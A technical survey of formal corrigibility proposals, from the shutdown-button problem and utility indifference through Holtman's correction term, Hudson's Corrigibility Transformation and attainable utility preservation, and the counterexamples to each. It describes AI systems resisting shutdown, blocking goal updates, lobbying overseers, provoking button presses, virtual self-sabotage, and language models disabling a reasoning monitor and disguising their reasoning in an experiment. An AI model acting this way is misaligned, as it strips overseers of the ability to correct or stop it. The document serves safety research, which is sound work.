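# Proposed corrigibility formulas and the counterexamples found against them

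## What a corrigibility formula must score, and what counts as a counterexample

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people it serves correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and does not resist, provoke or manipulate them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the technical literature and described such a system in four parts. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. Since 2019 several researchers have tried to replace this kind of description with a formula that assigns a number to any possible AI behaviour. Critics, and sometimes the inventors,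 then found behaviours that the formulas score wrongly. For example, Max Harms withdrew his 2024 formula after finding that it rewards ruining the world.

The principal is the person or group whose corrections the AI should accept. A policy is a complete rule for what the AI does in every situation. A value function gives each outcome a number for how much a possible principal would like it. The corresponding function for the AI is usually called its utility function. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For an AI that values only paperclips, an even chance of 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50.

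An AI that maximizes expected utility tends to have a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually achieve more of whatever it values while it is running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how widely this argument applies, since an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. This affects how common resistance will be, but a formula meant to guarantee corrigibility must still work whenever the incentive to resist exists.

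A formula gives a policy or a state a number, called its score. People can use the score as a measure. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, replays recorded runs of AI agents on ordinary tasks, inserts a shutdown request at different points and checks how the agent responds. People can also make the score an objective, so the AI looks for the policy with the highest score and carries it out.

### The three-step shutdown game

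Soares and colleagues worked on a deliberately small case. First the AI takes an action, a₁. Then the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI observes which (the observation is o). Finally the AI takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, a first and possibly faulty attempt at stating what they want, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The puzzle is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

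1. U gives the AI an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the AI maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination pays U_N if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. An AI with this function obeys the button. The trouble starts one step earlier, with the first action. Suppose that the AI makes 100 paperclips if it runs undisturbed, each worth one point, and that the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. The AI could spend effort worth five paperclips on tampering, either to bring that probability down to 10% or to push it up to 90%. Its expected utility then depends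 on the size of the shutdown reward:

| First action | Reward 10 | Reward 100 | Reward 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 55 | **100** | 150 |
| Make a press unlikely | **86.5** | 95.5 | 105.5 |
| Make a press likely | 18.5 | 99.5 | **189.5** |

With a reward of 10, the AI blocks its button, and with a reward of 200, it gets the button pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that both results hold in general. For tampering of this sort, there is always a reward low enough that the AI does better by blocking the button and one high enough that it does better by provoking a press. An AI that cannot reach its button might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press it.

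In the example, the AI has no incentive to tamper if the reward is between 88.75 and 101.25. If tampering loses it one paperclip instead of five, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25, so an AI that is good at tampering needs an almost exactly tuned reward. A well-tuned reward can also stop working when the AI's circumstances change. If the AI wins the lottery after its designers have set the reward, it has more to lose from shutdown, and if its prospects collapse, it has a reason to get itself switched off.

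Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for blocking the button, for deceiving people and for each further abuse, because the AI would still have its reason to deceive and would search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The objection applies to any formula that patches a bad incentive case by case, which is why so much of the later work looks for one quantity whose maximization would produce all the wanted behaviour.

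*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the puzzle to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its theorems show that agents satisfying some assumptions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

### Utility indifference

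The first serious candidate came from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper. Utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the AI expects the same whether or not the press comes:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[… | …; a₁] is the expected value under the stated condition, given the first action. The first half of f gives the AI the value it would have expected from carrying on, and the second half subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, no second action can change f, so the AI follows U_S and shuts down. Because the AI expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, it gains nothing from the tampering in the table and will not give up even a fraction of a paperclip to change the odds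 of a press.

The weakness follows from the same algebra. Once f has made the two branches equal, the value of a first action is E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the AI acts as though nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues drew two consequences from this.

Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown command, with a trivial delay. The delay counts against doing this work in the no-press branch, and f cancels any harm the runaway machines would do in the press branch, so the AI skips the work however great that harm is. The formula therefore fails desideratum 4 completely. Yet Arbital's online reference page *Utility indifference* lists, as one of the technique's goals, an AI that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself.

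The other consequence can be shown with a coin toss. The AI gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the AI could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The coin would then show heads in every case where the button stays unpressed, so building the arm is worth 10, and the AI builds it. Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. With higher stakes, the AI might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad luck, so that its programmers shut it down in exactly those cases. The researchers thought that a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder to them, because the compensation that makes indifference work also causes that problem.

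Koen Holtman later worked on a correction term of the same family. The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the AI's options as well as its rewards. It lets the AI refuse any update to its goal without losing reward, which makes sabotage that would reduce its reward pointless. It then rewards each action as though the AI had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Hudson reports that this satisfies desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that an extension addresses desideratum 4. The scheme does not strictly discourage blocking an update in ways that lose no reward. It is also narrower than the formulas in this field, because it turns one given goal into a corrigible version and does not score every policy on a general scale.

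### Deference from uncertainty, and its limit

A different idea is to give the AI a reason to let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan at once; announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a utility of zero.

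Suppose the robot believes the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting for a rational human, who allows the good plan and stops the bad one, has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore keeps its off switch, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

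The robot has reason to wait only if it is uncertain about the plan's value and the human is reliable enough. In the example, the value of waiting falls to 2 when the human decides wrongly 40% of the time, and at higher error rates the robot does better to act alone. A robot that is already certain of the plan's value learns nothing by waiting, so even a small rate of human error gives it a reason not to wait. Sometimes it is better for the robot not to defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the game but retains the condition that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. Designers can't simply add uncertainty to be safe, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful.

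The larger difficulty is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues had a crude example in 2015, an AI told to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would gladly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this kind of worry into a calculation. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

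In Carey's game, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the AI has to infer it from the human's instructions. The AI has the correct reward function in 90% of games. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error changes the risky action's value to 2 + 52θ, so it appears to be worth 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action either way. The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from the human's orders, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games. The human gets −50 in each of these, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other game, the average would be −0.6.

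Carey then hard-coded obedience to the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown afterwards, which yields 1 with a working AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the AI can take a detour around the state in which the button works. A naive version of utility indifference rewards the AI for shutdown with the utility it expected on reaching the button. Under this rule, the AI stayed correctable if the detour was slightly worse for it than the direct path, but not if the detour was slightly better.

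The sign error is a stylized fault, and Carey picked numbers that give it severe consequences, but the point about design still holds. The off-switch game theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about human values have the right form, and people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where something like that has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left faulty models to future work. Carey preferred a small module that watches for shutdown commands, is simple enough for engineers to verify, and keeps working when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

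### Two kinds of counterexample

A formula can fail by giving an incorrigible policy a high score, as utility indifference does with the policy of building the arm. It can also fail by giving a corrigible policy a low score. Under utility indifference, an AI that accepts a short delay to make its machinery obey the button scores lower than an AI that does not.

How much a counterexample matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose a formula scores a thousand policies, and its only mistake is to rank an incorrigible policy highest. Someone who uses it to check randomly chosen policies will be misled about once in a thousand checks, but an AI that maximizes the score will pick the bad policy every time. So an objective fails if the AI can carry out even one incorrigible policy that outscores every corrigible one. A more capable AI considers more policies, so it is more likely to find such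 a policy. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The harm from scoring a corrigible policy too low is less direct, because it depends on which policies rank above it.

Writers do not always make clear whether they intend a formula as an objective or as a measure. In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the commenter tailcalled responded to a formula by the AI researcher Alex Turner. tailcalled remarked that one usually comes up with such definitions "in order to select on them", and listed what an AI might do to maximize this one. Turner replied that he was thinking about what corrigibility is and had not proposed a solution. Both positions were reasonable, since the objections count against the formula as an objective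 but leave much of its interest as a measure. A measure can also become less reliable without anyone deciding to maximize it. *ShutdownMod* uses fresh recordings partly because fixed test scenarios can leak into models' training data.

### Influence in bits

Turner's formula belongs to a group that counts how much influence the human has, and the unit is the bit. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For a human instruction X and an AI action Y it is

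I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

with the sum running over all pairs of instruction and action. Suppose the human says "left" or "right" with equal probability and the AI always complies. Anyone who sees the AI move learns which of two equally likely instructions it received, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the AI complies 90% of the time it falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the AI moves at random it is zero.

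Mutual information is also zero if the human happens to say "left" every time, even with a perfectly obedient AI, because an instruction that never varies carries no information. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information obtainable under any pattern of instructions, so the obedient AI scores its full bit whatever the human says. Much of the literature calls this quantity "empowerment" when the input is someone's actions and the output is the future state of the world. Neither quantity measures whether the human gets what she asked for, so an AI that always goes the opposite way also scores 1 bit.

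## Reward terms that cancel the incentive to resist correction

Koen Holtman and Rubi Hudson each worked on changing the AI's rewards, but not its task, so that it loses nothing when people correct it. This approach is narrower than a general score of human influence.

In a simple example, an AI runs a factory for two steps and can make ten cars in each. Its goal gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the first step, the owners plan to install a new goal that subtracts 2 points for a petrol car and still gives 1 for an electric car. The AI can block the update by making one fewer car in the first step. If it allows the update, it gets 20 points for petrol cars and then 10 for electric ones, for a total of 30. If it blocks the update, it gets 18 and then 20, for a total of 38, so it blocks the update.

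### Holtman's correction term

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, closes this gap with a payment at the moment of correction. His agent lives in a world that moves in discrete steps. It knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and it searches all possible futures for the action with the highest expected sum of rewards, counting later rewards for less. The agent's reward function is part of the world, so the agent or anything else might rewrite it. R_N is the reward function for normal operation and R_S the one that should apply after somebody presses a button. The agent's reward in each step is

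R_N if nobody has pressed the button

R_S + f if somebody has just pressed it

R_S if somebody pressed it earlier

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

V(R_N) is the total reward that an agent with the old reward function would expect to receive from the present state onward, and V(R_S) is the same total for an agent with the new function. As in utility indifference, the compensating term leaves the AI neither better nor worse off after the button press.

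In the small factory, V(R_N) is 20 and V(R_S) is 10, so the compensatory reward is 10. Letting the update through is now worth 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, while blocking it is worth 38. What the AI builds in the second step can't change the compensatory reward, so it then makes electric cars.

The 2015 version of utility indifference calculated the compensation from one step before the button press, on the condition that nobody pressed the button. That condition gave the AI a reason to build an arm that presses the button after a losing coin toss. Holtman's term drops the condition and calculates the compensation from the state of the world when the button is pressed. He simulated a gamble that doubled one step's car production if the AI won, and led to no cars and a button press if it lost. With the 2015 term, the AI gambled even at a 30% chance of winning, while with Holtman's term it declined at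 40% and accepted at 60%. At 60% it still built the arm, because building it took no resources and the AI was indifferent to whether the button was pressed.

The main simulations use a larger factory that runs for 25 steps. People press the button after the sixth step unless the AI lobbies them. Each step of lobbying reduces output by one car and delays the press by an adjustable amount. Without the correction term, the AI lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when each step of lobbying could delay the press by at least a step and a half, people never pressed the button. With the term, the AI made petrol cars for six steps, let people press the button and then switched to electric cars, however effective lobbying would have been.

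### What the proof covers

Holtman proves that the AI acts exactly like an agent that has only R_N until the button is pressed, and like one that has only R_S from then on. This meets the first and fifth of the 2015 desiderata, which are to obey the button and otherwise do the task. The proof assumes that the AI can keep its reward function intact, that the value a reward function gives doesn't depend on which agent has it, and that nothing in the surrounding world reacts to which function is in the AI's computing core.

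Holtman also claims that the design meets all five desiderata and a sixth of his own, which is that the AI should look after the equipment it will need once somebody presses the button. For these claims he relies on engineering measures and on what he expects capable agents to do. The AI leaves the button alone only if interfering with it lowers output. When pressing or disabling the button had no effect on output, the AI became indifferent, and when either act raised that step's output by 1%, the AI did it. He therefore wants engineers to ensure that tampering lowers output. In one of his designs, a remote centre keeps sending signed permission to continue, and the AI treats silence as a button press, so it would have to break the encryption or raid the centre to escape shutdown.

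### What the corrected AI still does

Until the button press, the AI plans as though it will never happen, with some exceptions in corner cases. In one simulation, the AI stopped production in the sixth step to build a line that would double its output of petrol cars. The press came immediately afterwards, and the AI never used the line. In another, something was going to wreck the electric-car equipment at step ten. The AI could have prevented this at step three by giving up one car, but it didn't. The equipment failed three steps after the switch to electric cars. The AI could still make petrol cars, but these now lowered its score, so it made nothing.

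Holtman repairs the second fault with a penalty of 10,000 points, which applies whenever an agent with the new goal could no longer earn at least 5 points from the present state. The penalty also makes the AI avoid building a second assembly line that ignores stop signals, which it was otherwise indifferent about. But it would not prevent an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars. For that case, he relies on the expectation that capable agents will prefer helpers they can redirect. He also tried applying only 90% of the correction, so that the AI's planning would give some weight to what happens after the button is pressed. The AI then avoided the unstoppable line, but it began to lobby a little.

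An outsider can also bribe the AI with free petrol cars to delete the correction term from its own reward function. In the simulation, the AI refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But an attacker can exploit such a penalty by threatening to change the function unless the AI hands over two cars. The AI will hand them over even if the threat is not very credible.

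The oddest failure exploits the part of f that subtracts V(R_S). V(R_S) is calculated for a hypothetical agent whose whole reward function is R_S, whereas R_S is only one part of the real AI's function. Suppose the AI builds a device that can tell the two apart and wrecks electric-car production only when it detects the hypothetical agent. The device never disrupts real production, but it lowers V(R_S) and so raises f. In the two-step factory, building the device means making one fewer car, but it cuts V(R_S) from 10 to 0 and raises f from 10 to 20. The AI then gets 18 + 10 + 20 = 48 if the update comes, so it has an incentive to be updated. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In his simulation, the AI built the device and usually also lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier.

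He found the flaw when he could not finish his proof without assuming that the world is unaffected by which function the AI carries. His repaired term calculates both values for agents that physically contain the same reward function, so the device has no difference to detect. The proof for the repaired version assumes only that the AI can keep its reward function intact.

### Updating a goal more than once

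Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with a terminal through which people can install new reward functions as often as they like. Each update gives the AI a reward equal to the value of continuing under the old function minus the value of continuing under the new one, so the AI again behaves as though its current function will last forever. He calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that grants solar subsidies under a failing policy until the day the new policy takes effect. The comparison is partly a defence of this behaviour, since officials who plan this way do not spend the budget on lobbying to keep their programme.

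This version can still lobby to delay the update. Holtman added a second response to the simulation, in which people attack the factory and disable its petrol equipment if the AI keeps making petrol cars for three steps after the update. The real AI switches to electric cars, so it never provokes an attack. But the compensating reward depends on an imaginary AI that ignores the update and is attacked. By delaying the real update, the AI can make that imagined future more valuable.

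The AI lobbied when one act of lobbying could delay the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 and above. It lobbied even though it satisfies both safety properties that Holtman proves. He finds it encouraging that the incentive vanished in the most powerful agents. The results also mean that a designer who tests the AI at one level of influence cannot tell how it will behave at another. Holtman accepts the limitation because he sees no way to build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, while his term needs only signals that engineers know how to supply.

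### Finding the button in the world

In the abstract of the 2019 paper, Holtman offers a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Critics thought this promised too much. Their main complaint was that his proofs assume the agent's world model already contains the button as a labelled item, and that nobody knows how to reliably identify such an item in an advanced learning system's model. A channel that carries a 0 or a 1 is easy to find, but it carries the same 1 whether a person presses the button or a rock falls on it.

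He answered that the rock should stop the AI too. He did not trust any learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every future emergency, and an accidental stop is usually a smaller problem than a missed one. For learned models, he proposed testing the system and then keeping its surroundings close to the tested conditions, for example by confining it to a factory with physical barriers and a supervisor willing to use the kill switch. The critics replied that people might not survive the testing, and that indifference to the button was necessary but far from sufficient for corrigibility. He largely conceded the second point, since by "corrigible" he had meant an agent with his six listed properties, under stated conditions and with some remaining risk.

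This defence narrows the result. The correction term removes one motive to resist correction, but only in an agent whose inputs and reward function engineers have already secured. Much of the danger is that engineers might fail to secure them.

### Hudson's definition

Hudson argues that an earlier scheme for safe interruption works only if the AI's model of the world leaves out the AI itself and the shutdown signals, and says that Holtman's 2020 term has a similar problem. The criticism has some basis, because the 2020 proof requires that nothing outside the computing core react to the copy of the signal inside it. It applies less well to the 2019 paper, where the reward function is explicitly part of the world and the repaired term does not need the shielding condition.

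After publishing his theorems on the shutdown problem, Thornley proposed an agent that compares only histories of equal length, so that it has no incentive to prolong its own run. Hudson replies that this can reduce performance, and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. If one command in a million fails, an agent that has received a command might keep preparing for the case in which that command failed.

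Hudson's own definition also makes the AI's goal part of the state of the world. People send updates through designated channels, such as an official shutdown button, and the AI remains free to resist changes that arrive any other way. The definition compares two worlds. In one, updates work normally. In the other, designated updates silently fail in some set of states, and the AI keeps its goal. A goal is corrigible if

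the set of best actions under P = the set of best actions under P_C

from every state in which the AI has that goal, and for every choice of the states where updates fail. P stands for the probabilities of what happens next in the normal world, and P_C for those in the altered one. The idea is that a corrigible AI never chooses an action because it prevents an update, so a guarantee against updates should not change its choice. The original goal in the two-step factory fails this test. Blocking is best in the normal world, by 38 to 30, but if the update is bound to fail, working normally is best, by 40 to 38.

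### The transformation step by step

The construction turns a given goal into one that passes the test:

1. The designers give the AI a way to refuse any designated update at no cost. Every action now has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. For each action, the AI predicts the total reward it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused updates. Call this prediction Q.
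3. The AI receives Q as its whole reward for the step, whether it refuses or accepts. The payment comes after it chooses the action and before the action takes effect.
4. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ, on top.
5. The AI cares only about the payment for the current step. Hudson calls this being myopic, and it means that the discount factor on later rewards is zero.

The table gives the value of each choice in the factory's first step, with a bonus of 1.

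| First step | Original goal | With correction term | Transformed goal, refusing | Transformed goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten cars | 30 | **40** | 40 | **41** |
| Make nine and block the update | **38** | 38 | 38 | 39 |

Because the AI can refuse correction without effort, it has no reason to spend effort blocking it, so ten cars are better than nine. The bonus then makes accepting correction better than refusing it. The AI will end up with only 30 points under the old goal, but it has already received its 41 points and does not value any it gets afterward.

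The formal definition does not require the bonus to reward accepting updates. If the designers gave the bonus for refusing instead, the AI's best choice in both of the worlds that the definition compares would be to make ten cars and refuse. The goal would then pass as corrigible even though the AI refuses every update. Hudson's verbal description of a corrigible goal, as one that allows changes through designated channels, rules this case out, but the formal definition alone does not.

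Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for every original goal that does not value the AI's goals in themselves. Until the first update request arrives, an AI with the transformed goal also achieves the original goal as well as an AI with the original goal would, provided that the world treats the two AIs alike. Because the AI receives the reward before its action takes effect, it has no reason to resist an interruption halfway through, or to rewrite its own goal to gain reward.

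The performance guarantee compares the AI with one that refuses updates, and both plan as though no update will ever take effect. An AI with the transformed goal would therefore also build Holtman's useless assembly line in the sixth step, because its forecast includes years of petrol cars that its owners are about to forbid.

Hudson extends the right of refusal to every sub-agent the AI creates, and adds a penalty, larger than anything the AI could gain, for creating agents that lack the same property. The penalty depends on a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves open how to define that list in general.

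### Experiments on grids and language models

Hudson first tested the transformation with small neural networks that move around a grid. To reach a target worth 32 points, the AI must cross two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown attempt 90% of the time. Only one tile is a designated channel, and the AI can disable either by pushing a button. The intended behaviour is to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Hudson compared five versions over 64 training runs each: ordinary training, a bonus of 2 for shutting down, a bonus of 128, an AI that cannot refuse, and the transformation with δ set to 8.

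The transformed AI accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated one was, about as often as the tile sent a request. No other version accepted it in more than 10% of runs. Banning refusal is not enough, because the AI that could not refuse went to disable the designated tile in 63% and 80% of runs, respectively.

The other versions did poorly partly because training was short. All five began with practice runs in which the AI refused shutdown, then trained for 1,024 more episodes. An AI that collects 32 points at the target when it could get 128 for shutting down has not yet learned to maximize its reward. The transformation also gives its bonus every time the AI chooses to accept shutdown, so the AI learns faster than it would from a reward that arrives only when a shutdown occurs.

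In a second grid, the AI collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. With the transformation, the AI picked fruit whether or not it was supervised, and the update went through in 95% to 98% of cases. A large bonus for accepting the update did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but fell to 74% where it was scarce. The AI that could not refuse the update learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking fewer than one per run, compared with about eight for the ordinary AI. It also gathered fewer ripe fruit.

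The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. The prompt included an instruction to cheat and a warning that a monitor would read the models' reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected the plan. When the models could disable the monitor and had the goal of passing the tests without getting caught, they disabled it in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt meant to express the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. Attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from 17% to about 0.1%, and nearly all of them came from Kimi-K2.5.

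These numbers are weak evidence about the transformation, because the prompt told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions will therefore leave the monitor on. Hudson did not include a comparison prompt that simply forbids disabling it. Nobody trained these models on transformed rewards either, which Hudson names as the natural next test.

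### What the transformation depends on

The scheme requires the AI to believe that refusing an update prevents it. Suppose the AI thinks a refused update takes effect anyway 20% of the time. Its forecast for making ten cars is then 20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 38, the same as for blocking. If it expects refusal to fail more often than that, it blocks the update. The less output the AI loses by blocking, the less doubt it takes to make it block. If blocking reduced output by only a tenth of a car, an expected failure rate above 2% would be enough. The designers could base the forecast only on cases in which refusal succeeds, but they would then have to train the AI to make that more artificial prediction.

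Making refusal reliable gives the AI a working veto over every designated shutdown request, and the designers rely on the bonus to keep the AI from using it. If training fails to instil the transformed goal, the AI can escape correction more easily than it could without the veto.

Both formulas fail if the AI can block updates without losing anything by it. In the factory example, the two rows of the table would then have the same values in the correction-term column and the transformed-goal columns, so the AI might either block the update or allow it. Hudson therefore asks designers to ensure that the AI loses at least a little by interfering, much as Holtman does.

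The forecast is also hard to keep accurate. In Hudson's design, it comes from a second output of the same network that chooses the actions. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so ordinary experience helps train the forecast. But the AI must sometimes refuse an update to learn what follows a refusal, and a well-trained AI hardly ever does. Hudson suggests addressing this by letting a small share of acceptances fail at random. A predictor might also improve its accuracy by steering the AI toward actions with predictable results, which Hudson would counter by having two predictors compete.

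Myopia may be the most demanding assumption. If the AI in the factory gives some weight to its reward in the second step, it may refuse the update. By refusing, it would get 21 in that step, for ten petrol cars and the bonus. If it accepts, the new goal leads to electric cars, worth 11 on the same scale. The AI therefore loses a bonus of 1 now by refusing but gains 10 later, so it refuses if it values the next step's reward at more than a tenth of the present step's. A bonus above 10 would prevent this, but the designers would have to know how much the AI stands to lose in order to choose that figure, which is the tuning problem these formulas were meant to remove. Hudson thinks it reasonable to assume that networks are myopic by default and develop long-term goals only if something in training teaches them, but concedes that nobody can be certain. Training agents on long projects may well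 teach them such goals.

Finally, the protection covers only designated channels. In the first grid, the AI behaved as intended when it disabled the other shutdown tile. If the official button failed and an operator cut the power instead, the AI would still have its ordinary incentive to stop her, unless the designers had also designated the power supply.

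## Scores based on how many goals stay achievable

Before the bit-counting formula that tailcalled objected to, Alex Turner had tried two approaches that do not depend on designated channels. Both measure how well a range of goals could still be achieved after the AI acts, so the designers do not have to know which goal is right. Attainable utility preservation (2019) measures the AI's ability to achieve them, and non-obstruction (2020) measures the human's.

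### Penalizing changes in the AI's own abilities

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will get the AI's reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the AI has already wrecked the equipment it would need for the corrected task. The AI should therefore stay about as able to pursue other goals as it would have been if it had done nothing.

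The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not include the correct one. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the AI could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. The formula is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

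R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10, 6 and 4 on them after doing nothing. The scale is the sum of these scores, 20. If the robot smashes a machine in its way, it could then score only 2, 6 and 4. The penalty is the total change, 8, and with λ at 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27 points. If it instead takes another robot's tools and could then score 16, 8 and 4, the penalty is also 8, because gains in ability count against the robot as much as losses do.

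Turner and colleagues penalize gains in the AI's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, even though nobody minds if it gets better at the correct task. They do this to deter the AI from avoiding shutdown. An AI that expects people to switch it off could hide somewhere in the factory. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue almost every goal than being off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

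If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the AI never acted, the AI can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a point for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so every further moment with an intact vase adds to the penalty. The robot therefore collects its point and puts the vase back on the belt. To avoid this, they compare each action with doing nothing in that step only, which also means that an idle AI is never penalized.

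### The off-switch test

Comparing single steps can also understate the effect of disabling an off-switch when shutdown is some way off. For example, an AI's only auxiliary goal might be to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with each later step counting 90% as much as the one before. It will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at once, it can earn 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. If it waits a step, it can still disable the switch in the next one, and Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at 9. Disabling the switch therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, although it makes the difference between 10 points and none. Strictly, the AI also earns a point for the step it spends waiting, so waiting is worth 10 as well and the penalty should be zero.

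Their remedy is to look further ahead. The AI predicts what happens if it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. The penalty is now large because the AI is running at the end of the first future but off at the end of the second.

The test used a small grid where the AI earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and can disable its off-switch by touching it. If the AI leaves the switch alone, the episode ends after two steps, before it can reach the goal. The best behaviour is still to allow the shutdown and earn no points. The auxiliary goals were 30 functions that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The planning agents had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead.

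| Agent | Leaves the switch alone? |
|---|---|
| No penalty | No |
| Full method, looking ahead | **Yes** |
| Single-step comparison, learned without a model | Only if λ is above 1 |
| Comparison with the starting state | Only if λ is above 1 |
| Comparison with never having acted | **Yes** |
| Penalty for losses of ability only | No |
| Relative reachability | No |

Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Krakovna and other colleagues, penalizes an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. It ignores gains in reachability, so it gives the AI no reason to accept shutdown. The agent that compared the present with what would have happened if it had never acted passed the shutdown level, but in another level it put the vase back on the belt. Only the full method behaved as intended in all five levels.

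Raising λ above 1 does not really fix the single-step version. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the goal is worth 1 − λ in total. When λ is above 1, this total is negative, so the AI leaves the switch alone only because it has no reason to reach the goal, and it does not finish the other levels either.

Surprisingly, the goals could be random, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. An AI can't pursue anything when it is off, so whether it is on or off affects how achievable almost any goal is.

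The test is narrow, though. The level has only about 19 states, and the shutdown falls well inside the nine-step horizon. If people planned to switch the AI off after the horizon ended, preventing the shutdown could again incur almost no penalty. The formula also gives an AI a reason not to shut itself down when ordered to, even though it gives the AI a reason to let a shutdown happen. Suppose someone orders a robot to power down, and it would keep running if it ignored the order. Obeying cuts every auxiliary value to zero, so the robot incurs the full penalty λ.

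### Armstrong's helper

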